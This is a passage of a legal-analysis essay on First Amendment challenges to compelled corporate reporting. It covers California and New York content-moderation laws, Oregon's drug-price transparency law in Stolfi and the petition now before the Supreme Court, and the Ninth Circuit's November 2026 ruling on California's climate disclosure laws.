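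The test for facial challenges is usually hard for companies to meet, but it was easy in both California cases because every company had to answer the same questions. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) lifted the injunction against the children's law as a whole and against its age-estimation requirement, because NetChoice had not shown the full range of situations they covered. The impact assessment remained blocked. A standard reporting form is therefore easier to challenge in a single lawsuit than a rule about conduct, which may affect speech in some businesses and not in others.

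A challenge can fail even when a law raises the same First Amendment question for every business it covers. In 2024 the court declined to block a requirement that businesses present privacy information and terms of service in language children can understand. The requirement compels speech from every covered business, but much of that speech is likely to be factual and uncontroversial.

### The opposite result in New York

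New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, signed in December 2024, covers social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million, according to The Jerusalem Post. Companies must report how they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation, disinformation, harassment and foreign political influence, according to Engadget. X sued in June 2025.

Judge John Cronan, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed the case on August 26, 2026. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (Stempel, 2026) reports that X had objected to disclosing "highly sensitive and controversial speech" under threat of lawsuits and large fines. Cronan applied Zauderer review and held that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about X's policies and was reasonably related to helping people make informed choices about using social media.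 California had claimed nearly the same interest for AB 587. Cronan also observed that business decisions always involve "discretion, judgment, and opinions." A company uses judgment to set a price, for example, but the price it charges is still a fact.

Second Circuit decisions, unlike those of the Ninth Circuit, bind federal judges in Manhattan. In *Volokh v. James*, law professor Eugene Volokh and the video platform Rumble challenged another New York law, which requires platforms to have a policy on "hateful conduct" and a way for users to complain about it. The Second Circuit reasoned in 2025 that the result depended on whether a platform could comply by disclosing its own policy, without adopting the state's definition. If so, Zauderer review would apply and the law would survive. The court asked New York's highest court whether the law allowed this.

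In June 2026 that court adopted the milder reading by four votes to three. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* quotes the majority's view that the requirements "compel transparency by networks rather than endorsement". The dissenters thought the majority had removed the definition from the statute, leaving companies unsure what the state might enforce. Mann and Polster (2026), in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct*, expect the ruling to save the law.

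Platforms in California were also free to leave the listed categories undefined. The Second Circuit treated a platform's freedom to use its own policy as decisive, whereas Smith considered it immaterial, or at least not enough to make the report commercial speech. The New York approach is more convincing for written policies that already govern the service, because users need to know those rules even if they disagree with them. It is less convincing on the pressure a state creates by choosing the subjects. An appeal in X's New York case would go to the Second Circuit. If that court upheld the law, the two appeals courts would disagree about nearly identical reports, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

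### Reporting what a company did and stating what it thinks

The Ninth Circuit's two decisions distinguish a company's record of its own conduct, such as a count of privacy requests, from its opinion on a contested subject, such as which content harms children. In *Stolfi*, the court did not extend either decision to Oregon's drug-price reports.

The first question, from the children's law, is whether the design of a service could expose children to harmful, or potentially harmful, content. A company's records don't contain the answer, so the company has to define harm, predict what children will see and defend both judgments to the attorney general. The answer is an opinion even if the company expresses it as a percentage, because the percentage depends on what the company counted as harmful.

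The second question, from AB 587, is how many of the posts a company flagged as hate speech it then removed. The Ninth Circuit blocked this question along with the definitions, although it should survive under a simple distinction between conduct and opinion, since the company only has to count what it has already done. The number depends on what the company considers hate speech, but a count of all posts removed for breaking the rules also depends on how the company reads its rules, and the Texas law required general statistics of that kind. The difference is that California named the category. A state that asked for total removals, without mentioning hate speech, would have a much better chance in the Ninth Circuit, though its residents would learn less about the subject that prompted the law.

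## Oregon's drug law, which makes companies report costs including safety research

Oregon requires drug companies to report mostly prices and costs, including what they spend on "ongoing safety and effectiveness research", whereas the California laws that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 required companies to report their views on harmful content. The drug industry challenged Oregon's law as compelled speech, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Stolfi* in August 2025. No other ruling comes as close to addressing a mandate to disclose safety spending. But the industry argued mainly about a different part of the law, and it has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

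### What drug companies must report

Oregon passed the Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act, or HB 4005, in 2018. A manufacturer must report on a drug if its national list price is $100 or more for a month's supply, or for a course of treatment shorter than a month, and that price rose by a net 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. For example, a company that raised a drug's price from $200 a month to $225, a 12.5 percent increase, would have to report.

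For each such drug the company reports:

- its name, its price, the percentage increase and how long it has been on the market
- its price when it first went on sale, and the increase in each of the past five years
- the ten highest prices anyone paid for it in other countries during the past year
- the name of any generic version
- the factors that contributed to the price increase
- research and development costs that public funds paid for
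- the company's direct costs to manufacture, market and distribute the drug, and to carry out ongoing safety and effectiveness research on it
- the company's sales revenue and profit from the drug in the past year
- anything else the company considers relevant, and documents to support the report

The reports go to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services, which must post the information on its website, except for trade secrets.

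The department's regulations made the duty to report "factors" much heavier. They required a company to write a narrative explaining every major influence, financial or not, on its decision to raise the price and on the size of the increase. In 2025, while the appeal was pending, the department made this narrative voluntary, but the statute still requires companies to report the factors.

### How the cost figures became part of the case

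The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), a trade association for drug makers, sued in December 2019. When it asked for judgment without a trial, its First Amendment argument covered only the duty to explain price increases. In 2024, Judge Michael Mosman of the federal district court in Oregon agreed that this duty was unconstitutional. He struck down the entire list because he thought Oregon had waited too long to argue severability, meaning that the rest of the list could stand without that duty. He did not analyse the other items, including the duty to report safety research costs.

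Mosman accepted that the reports were commercial speech but declined to apply Zauderer review, because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial topic. He then held that the law failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because Oregon had no data showing that the law would lower drug prices.

The Ninth Circuit reversed him on the speech claim by two votes to one. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented. Koh noted that Oregon had no reason to discuss severability earlier, since PhRMA had attacked one item. She wrote that even if some items had been unconstitutional, the right course would have been to remove those and keep the rest.

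### Two approaches to government reporting requirements

Koh had to choose a starting point for reviewing government reporting requirements. The two sides proposed different ones, and the Ninth Circuit gave each a name:

- **The presumptively strict approach**, which PhRMA favored, treats a report to an agency like a statement to the public. Strict scrutiny applies unless the report counts as commercial speech.
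- **The potentially strict approach**, which Oregon favored, reserves strict scrutiny for reports that make a company express a political or ideological view. Routine economic reports would typically need little First Amendment analysis.

The choice matters most for reports that are neither commercial nor political. Koh's example was Form 990, a public form on which nonprofit organisations report their revenue, spending and highest earners' pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A charity's finances are not an offer to sell anything, so the presumptively strict approach would probably subject this long-established form to strict scrutiny, while the potentially strict approach would not.

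Koh preferred Oregon's approach, and found support for it in three decisions from other appeals courts:

- In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit enforced an IRS demand for the names of people behind certain cash payments to a lawyer, Richard Sindel. The court reasoned that he only had to pass on facts his clients had given him, not spread a message he disagreed with.
- In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the SEC why its holdings should stay confidential. The D.C. Circuit upheld that duty under a test close to rational basis review.
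- In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the First Circuit upheld a Maine law that made pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for health plans, disclose conflicts of interest and financial arrangements to their clients. Its controlling opinion contains the passage about thousands of routine disclosure rules.

Bea answered that none of the three decisions involved a law like Oregon's. The information in Sindel went to the tax authorities, who need it to do their job. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on what managers told the SEC in confidence and put off the question of public reports. Maine's disclosures went to clients, to whom the benefit managers owed special duties. He was right about these differences. The decisions show that courts do not always apply strict scrutiny to compelled facts, but none of them upheld a duty to supply information that a state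 would post online. Koh relied on Supreme Court decisions to support that kind of duty.

### Why Riley matters to a reporting law

*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) concerned professional fundraisers, companies that collect donations for charities and keep a share. North Carolina made them tell people, before asking for money, what percentage of their collections over the previous 12 months had reached charities.

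The state argued that this was merely commercial speech because it concerned the fundraiser's profit. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the figure would be commercial speech by itself. But the state had required fundraisers to include it in an appeal for charity, which the First Amendment fully protects, and the Court held that the two could not be separated. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law.

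One reason was that North Carolina had a milder option. It already made fundraisers file detailed financial forms, and the Court said the state could generally publish those forms itself. Donors could then learn the same facts without the fundraiser having to recite them during an appeal. The Court added that the state could constitutionally require fundraisers to disclose certain financial information to it.

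The state could apparently collect the number and publish it, even though it could not make a fundraiser tell it to a donor. The Ninth Circuit took this as a strong sign that a duty to file financial information does not face strict scrutiny, even if the figures are unflattering and the state publishes them. Otherwise the Supreme Court would have recommended a presumptively unconstitutional alternative.

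Bea read *Riley* differently. He argued that the percentage a fundraiser keeps is the price of its services, much like a stockbroker's commission, and that a price is commercial speech wherever it appears. On his reading, the Supreme Court approved only the filing of prices. This is plausible, since the Court had assumed that the percentage was commercial. But the percentage also shows donors how a business divided the money it received, which makes it more like a spending figure than an explanation of a pricing decision. *Riley* therefore supports Oregon's cost items better than it supports the narrative that the parties were fighting about. Even that support is weak, because nobody in *Riley* had challenged the filing requirement.

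Bea also feared that legislatures would avoid strict scrutiny by turning direct disclosure requirements into filings. They probably would, but the Court in *Riley* more or less encouraged this, reasoning that a filing interferes less with what the company wants to say.

Koh thought the potentially strict approach sounder but did not adopt it. Oregon's law survived under both approaches, so she left open whether the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required the harsher, presumptively strict one. Bea called her discussion dicta, meaning remarks that are unnecessary to a court's decision and do not ordinarily bind later judges. A state defending a safety-spending mandate could quote her discussion, but it would also have to prepare for the presumptively strict approach.

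### Why the reports were commercial speech

As PhRMA argued the case, the outcome depended on whether the reports were commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the reports communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Koh held that they do, because they give buyers economic information about particular drugs on the market. Companies already disclosed much of this information to the public or to federal agencies, including list prices, sales revenue and the names of generic alternatives.

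She dealt with the more sensitive items in one sentence, describing costs, profits and reasons for price increases as "no less tethered to commercial transactions". She later gave a fuller reason. The information has no expressive meaning apart from sales, she argued, since it makes little sense to discuss what a company spends on distributing a drug without discussing sales of that drug. People argue about what counts as hate speech, by contrast, whether or not they use social media. That was her main ground for distinguishing *X Corp.*

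PhRMA objected that a company's reasons for raising a price are opinions. Koh answered that what a company considered is historical fact, and that companies may add anything they like, including blaming others. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that a short list would be enough, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Sellers also explain price increases voluntarily, and Koh cited a restaurant that used its menu to blame a surcharge on the cost of eggs.

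She gave too little argument for moving from prices to costs. The seller's costs, unlike the price, are not a term of the sale, and a customer pays the same whatever the company spent on safety research. The law's purpose partly justifies this step. Oregon wanted to help purchasers negotiate discounts, and a purchaser who knows what a drug costs to make and study can judge whether the company's explanation for a price increase is believable. That argument works because the spending figure relates to one drug and one price increase.

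### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

The Ninth Circuit classified the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether Zauderer review applied.

Oregon's interest went beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity, which Koh accepted is generally not enough to count as a substantial interest. The state wanted fair bargaining in a market full of information asymmetry, and it also buys drugs itself. In 2022 its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs.

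**Did the law directly advance that interest?** Mosman had faulted Oregon for citing no empirical evidence that transparency laws reduce drug prices. Koh replied that the state's goal was to inform buyers and give them leverage, and that it had never promised lower prices. She thought it common sense that publishing prices and costs would serve that goal.

In a footnote, she mentioned figures from a group supporting Oregon, though the ruling did not depend on them. Vermont passed a similar law in 2016, and over the next four years the number of drugs with price increases large enough to require reporting fell by 79 percent. This is weak evidence of lower prices, because other things may have held prices down in those years and a company can avoid reporting by keeping each increase just below the threshold.

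PhRMA's only argument on appeal that the law burdened more speech than necessary was that it unfairly left out other businesses in the supply chain. Koh answered that a government may deal with a problem one part at a time, and that this step of the test guards against too much regulation, not too little. She also relied on *Riley*, because Oregon had chosen the method the Supreme Court recommended in that case, which was for the state to publish the information itself.

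PhRMA did not argue that a shorter list would have been enough, so Koh had no reason to ask whether buyers need to know about safety research to negotiate, or whether total costs would serve them just as well. A company challenging a different law could raise those questions, and the state would need more than common sense to answer them.

### How far the ruling reaches

Koh wrote that every item on the list is constitutional, so *Stolfi* upholds a duty to report spending on safety research. But it is a weak precedent on that point, because nobody argued separately against the cost figures and Koh did not specifically discuss safety research.

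The figures are also tied to individual products. After a large increase in a drug's price, the company must tell a state that buys drugs in bulk what it spent on that drug. The Ninth Circuit stressed this close connection to sales when Bea accused it of setting no limit on what a state could demand, and it described its analysis as confined to the facts. A law that required a company to report its total safety budget, regardless of what it sold or whether its prices had changed, would lack the connection that made these reports commercial speech.

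### Which items Judge Bea would have struck down

Bea thought the state could probably require companies to report the current price and its recent increase, the time on the market, the sales revenue, the price history and the foreign prices. He called the other items "pricing strategy" and would have applied strict scrutiny to them, which Oregon did not claim its law could pass. This group included the explanation of the increase, the names of generic versions, publicly funded research costs, profits and all the direct costs, and he expressly named safety and effectiveness research. He would have sent the case back for Mosman to decide whether the valid items could stand without the others.

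Most of his dissent from the Ninth Circuit's ruling is about the explanation, and that part is persuasive. He wrote that a person buying a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to reveal management's tariff forecasts or its estimates of what competitors will charge. Drug prices are also a political subject. In a Gallup survey before the 2024 election, 47 percent of respondents said reducing drug costs was the most important issue for their vote or one of the most important.

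Bea also showed that the majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *X Corp.* A platform's definition of hate speech in its own rules is also a matter of historical fact, yet the Ninth Circuit had treated a statement of that definition as an opinion. A narrative about why a company raised a price requires at least as much judgment.

Bea had much less to say against the cost figures. He argued that a form asking mainly about costs implies that only higher costs can justify a higher price. Koh compared the form to a nutrition label, where everyone knows the government chose the categories. Bea replied that this would excuse any compelled message, because readers could always attribute it to the government. His reply is persuasive when the state dictates a loaded phrase, as the SEC did with conflict minerals, but a dollar figure for distribution costs carries very little message of its own.

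He also did not explain why a state may demand a drug's sales revenue but not its profit or costs, when none of these is a term of the sale. A company fighting a mandate to disclose safety spending could cite his dissent, since he would not let a state demand safety research costs, but the company would have to supply most of the reasoning itself.

### Trade secrets and the takings claim

In addition to its speech claim, PhRMA brought a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A trade secret is property under Oregon law, and it can lose all its value once competitors learn it. HB 4005 normally keeps trade secrets off the state's website, but it lets the department publish one if the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA argued that every such publication would be a taking without payment.

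Companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. As of the August 2025 ruling, the department had never published any of this information. PhRMA could still sue because the state had not promised to refrain from publishing it, and the state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced the department's decision not to publish.

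These numbers are also relevant to the speech claim, in a way the court did not discuss. The common-sense case for the law depends on the information reaching people who buy drugs. If companies have claimed their cost figures as secrets, private buyers have never seen them and cannot have used them to negotiate.

On the merits, the Ninth Circuit followed *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the only Supreme Court decision on whether disclosing a trade secret is a taking. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret data in order to sell pesticides. The answer depended on what the law had told the company when it handed the data over:

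| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | EPA had to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 1978 | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

Under this reasoning, a company can count on secrecy only if the government has promised it. Koh placed HB 4005 in the last row because the law warns companies that the state may publish their information. Oregon's general trade secret law had contained a similar exception since 1987.

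PhRMA answered that Monsanto had received a federal registration in return, whereas selling a lawful drug is not a benefit granted by the state. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court had refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. Koh thought drugs were closer to pesticides than to raisins, because governments have long regulated drugs and pesticides heavily. She added that a company that valued its secrets more than its Oregon sales could stop selling there. That is harder than it sounds because, as PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) points out, the law covers any manufacturer whose drug someone sells in the state, so a company might have to stop supplying national wholesalers to escape it.

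All three judges rejected the takings claim, but only as a facial challenge, in which PhRMA had to show that every possible publication would be a taking. The department might publish only part of a secret compilation and leave most of its value intact. The ruling still allows a company to seek compensation if the state publishes a particular secret. Under *Monsanto*, a state that promises to keep companies' figures confidential and later publishes them is in a weaker position than one that never made the promise.

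### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it on February 20, 2026, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). The name changed because Sean O'Day now heads the department that enforces the law. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) gives the two questions that PhRMA wants answered:

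1. Does a government reporting requirement face only intermediate scrutiny, and pass it, as long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" that are "product-specific"?
2. Do companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret, for the purposes of a takings claim?

Both questions assume that the Ninth Circuit laid down a general rule. The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) denies this and asks a narrower question, whether a law that makes a drug company report pricing information to the government violates the company's right to free speech. Oregon argues that the judges applied settled law to an unusual market. The opinion partly supports Oregon, since Koh tied her conclusions to drug sales and declined to choose between the two approaches to reporting requirements.

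Oregon described the evidence less accurately. It told the justices that the Ninth Circuit had upheld the law only because of a "demonstrated correlation" between disclosure and the law's goals. But that correlation was the Vermont figure, which concerned price increases, and Koh had said in the same footnote that lowering prices was not the law's stated goal.

PhRMA objected to that figure. Its more serious criticism of the ruling, which builds on Kavanaugh's point in the meat label case, was that no disclosure law could fail if reducing information asymmetry is a good enough reason and common sense is good enough proof. Koh's partial answer was the state's interest in fair bargaining and its role as a buyer. But she did not say how large an asymmetry must be, or how much a disclosure must reduce it, before the government may compel speech.

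PhRMA has also expanded its challenge beyond the duty to explain price increases. It now tells the Supreme Court that profit margins and research costs also describe neither the drug nor the terms of a sale. It distinguishes securities filings because an investor is buying part of the company and so needs to know how it is run. Under that theory, a company could have more trouble objecting to disclosing a spending figure to shareholders than to reporting the same figure to a state agency.

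In March, the AI company xAI supported PhRMA in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). A lower court had relied on *Stolfi* in xAI's own case against a California law on training data. xAI argued that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has no limit, since consumers might also like to know how Rolex sets its prices, whether Whole Foods buys its groceries from sustainable sources, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. The Rolex example is fair, because it differs from Oregon's law mainly in the product, but the bankers' hours are a stretch, since they are not economic information about anything a customer buys.

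xAI also contended that intermediate scrutiny was designed for laws that restrict advertising and has no place where a company is not speaking at all. It would confine Zauderer review to misleading advertisements, with a possible exception for traditional health and safety warnings. If the Supreme Court agreed on both points, the ordinary reports that businesses send to agencies would be exposed to strict scrutiny, including reports that contain nothing but figures.

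On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, whether they should hear the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, writes that the Court makes about a dozen such requests each term out of thousands of petitions, and quotes an estimate that it hears 70 to 75 percent of those cases. Morgan, who works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants PhRMA to win, compares Oregon's law to corporate espionage. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the fact that the department has published no claimed trade secrets.

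A litigation tracker at Georgetown Law listed the petition as pending in September 2026, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided since then whether to take the case. If the Court takes the case, it could rule only on the duty to explain price increases, or it could narrow the definition of commercial speech and put both that duty and the duty to report costs in doubt. For now, *Stolfi* binds federal district judges in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

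## California's climate disclosure laws and the November 2026 ruling

The drug reports in *Stolfi* each concerned one product, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that connection when it classified them as commercial speech. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California climate reporting laws, the court had to decide whether facts about a company as a whole could also qualify. On November 9, 2026, it let the state keep collecting greenhouse gas emissions data from companies' own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that California probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or describe their financial risks from climate change.

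### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023, making California the first state to require such disclosures. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, requires US companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions every year. SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, requires those with revenue above $500 million to report on climate risk every two years. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Both laws cover private and publicly traded companies.

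SB 253 uses the same three emissions scopes that figured in the dispute over the federal climate rule, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines them. For a soft drinks company, Scope 1 would include its boilers and delivery trucks, and Scope 2 the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would include the farms that grow its sugar, the factories that make its cans and the shop refrigerators that chill its drinks.

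The company can calculate its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from its own fuel and electricity bills. If it bought 10 million kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would report 2,000 metric tons under Scope 2. Scope 3 emissions are harder to calculate. The company could ask its can supplier for a figure, but if the supplier had none, the company might multiply its spending on cans by an industry average for emissions per dollar. That estimate would rise whenever cans became more expensive, even if making them caused no more pollution.

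California scheduled Scope 1 and 2 reports for 2026 and Scope 3 reports, which the federal rule never required, for 2027.

SB 261 requires a narrative about climate-related financial risk, which it defines as a material risk of harm to "immediate and long-term financial outcomes" from physical and transition risks. Physical risks include floods and droughts. Transition risks come from changes in law, technology and demand as economies move away from fossil fuels. A company must also describe what it has done to reduce these risks or adapt to them, following a framework that an international task force published in 2017. The soft drinks company might write that drought threatens the water supply at one of its plants, that a carbon tax would make its cans more expensive, and that it is looking for a second source of water.

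### How the case reached the Ninth Circuit

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. Besides their First Amendment claim, they argued that the federal Clean Air Act displaced the laws and that California was burdening interstate commerce. Judge Otis Wright, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, dismissed those other claims.

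On August 13, 2025, the judge also refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the laws while the case continued. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, he found the emissions figures "purely factual and uncontroversial", the wording used in Zauderer review, and thought the risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

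The challengers appealed. In their opening brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025), they argued that neither law regulated commercial speech and that Zauderer review did not apply. They also wanted both laws blocked during the appeal. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), they contended that investor "curiosity" cannot justify compelled speech, that nobody had shown the laws would meaningfully reduce emissions, and that the state had no proof of widespread corporate deception.

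With SB 261's first deadline set for January 1, 2026, the challengers took the same request to the US Supreme Court on November 10, 2025. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2025) blocked SB 261 but not SB 253 during the appeal, and the court gave no reasons. The challengers then withdrew their Supreme Court application, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

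Judges Jacqueline Nguyen and Mark Bennett heard the appeal on January 9, 2026, with Kiyo Matsumoto, a district judge from Brooklyn. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that Nguyen raised the possibility that the laws regulated conduct rather than speech. In that case, the First Amendment would have mattered much less. The judges also kept asking both sides how burdensome Scope 3 reporting would be, according to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*.

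Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, which Matsumoto joined. They treated the laws as regulations of speech and reached different results for three sets of duties:

| Duty | Commercial speech? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid |
| Report Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | No | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
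| Report climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

### Why a company's own emissions count as commercial speech

Although an emissions report offers nothing for sale, the majority classified it as commercial speech because Scope 1 and 2 figures are facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions", meaning deals in which a company raises money, such as share sales or loans. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the central comparison, that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". A company with high emissions may be a riskier investment, much as a product with a warning label may be a riskier purchase.

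This goes further than *Stolfi*, in which the transaction was the sale of a particular drug. An emissions total covers everything a company does, whether or not the company changes a price or launches a product. The majority could still call the disclosure commercial because it treated the investor as the customer and a stake in the company as the product. Judge Srinivasan had suggested something similar in his conflict minerals dissent, and the SEC had argued for it in defending the federal climate rule, but neither had persuaded a court to adopt it.

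Srinivasan's version would have covered nearly any fact about a public company. The majority required the information to be factual and about the company's own operations, as well as relevant to investors. These limits exclude a platform's opinions about hate speech, even if those opinions affect its advertising revenue. But the majority's version would still cover workplace injuries, water use, staff turnover and many other figures that no state has yet demanded from every large company.

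Private companies are an awkward fit for the theory that a report is commercial speech because it bears on a capital transaction. Many of them do raise capital, by borrowing from banks or selling stakes to investment funds. But SB 253 also applies to a family business with high enough revenue, even if it has no debts and wants no outside investors. The challengers argued that California should have covered only public companies, and the majority rejected this as a reason to strike down the requirement. Intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to draw a perfect line. It is less obvious that such a family business's report is commercial speech at all under this theory.

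The majority also had to distinguish rulings such as *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to reports on content moderation. It pointed out that SB 253 does not make a company "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions" or endorse the state's climate policies. The distinction is convincing because, even if an activist uses the emissions figure to shame a company, the company has not had to describe itself in the activist's terms, as it would have under the conflict minerals rule.

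### The evidence for Scope 1 and 2 reporting

The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and, as in *Stolfi*, did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. It therefore avoided the difficult questions of whether a figure can be "uncontroversial" when the subject is climate change and whether *Zauderer* review covers disclosures that do not correct misleading speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, however, California needed evidence.

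The majority accepted two of California's three reasons for the law as substantial interests: reducing the information asymmetry between companies and investors, and reducing emissions. It also held that Scope 1 and 2 reports directly advance both. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) had supported the state on the investor interest, arguing in a brief that the laws would give Californians reliable climate information about the companies they invest in.

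The majority credited studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. The weight this figure deserves depends on what the studies compared. Emissions that fall after a mandate may have been falling already because of cheaper renewable power or a weak economy. A good study therefore compares companies under the mandate with similar companies outside it, before and after it began, and attributes only the difference between the two groups' changes to reporting. Even a sound result from one program may not apply to another. A company that already publishes its emissions voluntarily has less reason to change when a law requires it to publish them.

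Those doubts would matter a good deal under strict scrutiny but matter less under intermediate scrutiny. Measured reductions are also better evidence than the SEC had for the conflict minerals label or Oregon had for its drug reports.

The court rejected California's third reason, preventing misleading speech. The state argued that some companies deceive consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible or publicising climate commitments. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It also found that some of the state's examples, such as a company that used green branding while lobbying against climate legislation, were not inherently misleading. The court was right not to treat that company's conduct as deception, because a company can consistently want lower emissions and oppose a particular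 bill.

This failure did not affect the Scope 1 and 2 requirement, because the other two interests were enough to support it. The requirement would have failed if the court had made the state show that it was correcting deception, as many business plaintiffs say it must.

The challengers also argued that California could estimate companies' emissions itself, but the majority was not persuaded. A company has its own fuel and electricity bills, while a state agency would have to guess at much of what they contain.

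### Why Scope 3 failed

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" (a company's suppliers and customers) and have too little to do with the company's own operations or with capital transactions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and assumed, without deciding, that California's interests were compelling.

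The Scope 3 requirement failed because it was not narrowly tailored. A company can get Scope 3 data by asking its suppliers, contractors and other businesses, or it can use industry averages and other substitutes. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling disclosure when the state could rely on voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. It also considered the link between Scope 3 emissions and an informed investment decision "too attenuated", because emissions elsewhere in the value chain have only a remote effect on a company's own risks.

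California's argument that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions also failed, because the state had submitted no relevant evidence for it. The studies that helped it defend the Scope 1 and 2 requirements were about a different kind of report.

The level of scrutiny made a large difference to the argument that the state could estimate emissions itself. That argument failed against the Scope 1 and 2 requirements under intermediate scrutiny, but it was part of the successful challenge to the Scope 3 requirement under strict scrutiny. State estimates of Scope 3 emissions would hardly be more reliable than companies' own, since an agency would use the same industry averages, but they would not compel companies to speak, which matters a great deal under strict scrutiny.

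### Whether the line between Scope 2 and Scope 3 makes sense

The majority's distinction between a company's own emissions and other people's is a matter of degree. Scope 2 emissions come from a power station that usually belongs to somebody else. The soft drinks company is connected to them because it chose to buy the electricity, just as it chose to buy the cans. Its Scope 2 figure may depend on an average too, for the whole grid. The practical difference is that the company has one electricity supplier with a meter and several hundred other suppliers without one.

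Courts have also accepted disclosures about third parties as commercial speech. Meat labels, for instance, stated where an animal was born, even though the company selling the meat may not have owned the ranch. What others did to a product before it reached the shop can be useful information about it.

The majority's reasoning is weakest for companies whose products cause most of their emissions. Scope 3 includes what customers emit when they use a product, so an oil company has to count emissions from the fuel that drivers burn. An investor worried about a future carbon tax would learn far more from that figure than from the emissions of the company's offices. If emissions figures work like warnings to investors, this is the one an oil company's investors most need. The same is true of a carmaker, whose customers also care how much fuel a car uses. The case against disclosure is stronger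 for a supermarket chain, which would have to add up rough estimates for thousands of products it neither makes nor uses.

The best argument against Scope 3 reporting is that the data are poor, which is a reason to doubt that the requirement works but doesn't make the reports noncommercial. A price statement is commercial speech even when the price is wrong. The majority could have ruled more narrowly and more convincingly by assuming that Scope 3 reports were commercial and holding that they failed intermediate scrutiny anyway, because California had no evidence that they reduce emissions and had not shown that such rough figures help investors.

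It would also have left California more room to improve its case. For example, the state could argue that companies can easily manipulate their Scope 1 and 2 figures if they don't have to report Scope 3. Suppose the soft drinks company makes its own cans, then sells that factory and buys the same cans from the new owner. Its Scope 1 emissions fall, although the factory pollutes as much as before, and only a Scope 3 report would show where the emissions went. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove that companies do this and that nothing milder than a full Scope 3 report would catch it.

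### Why the risk reports failed

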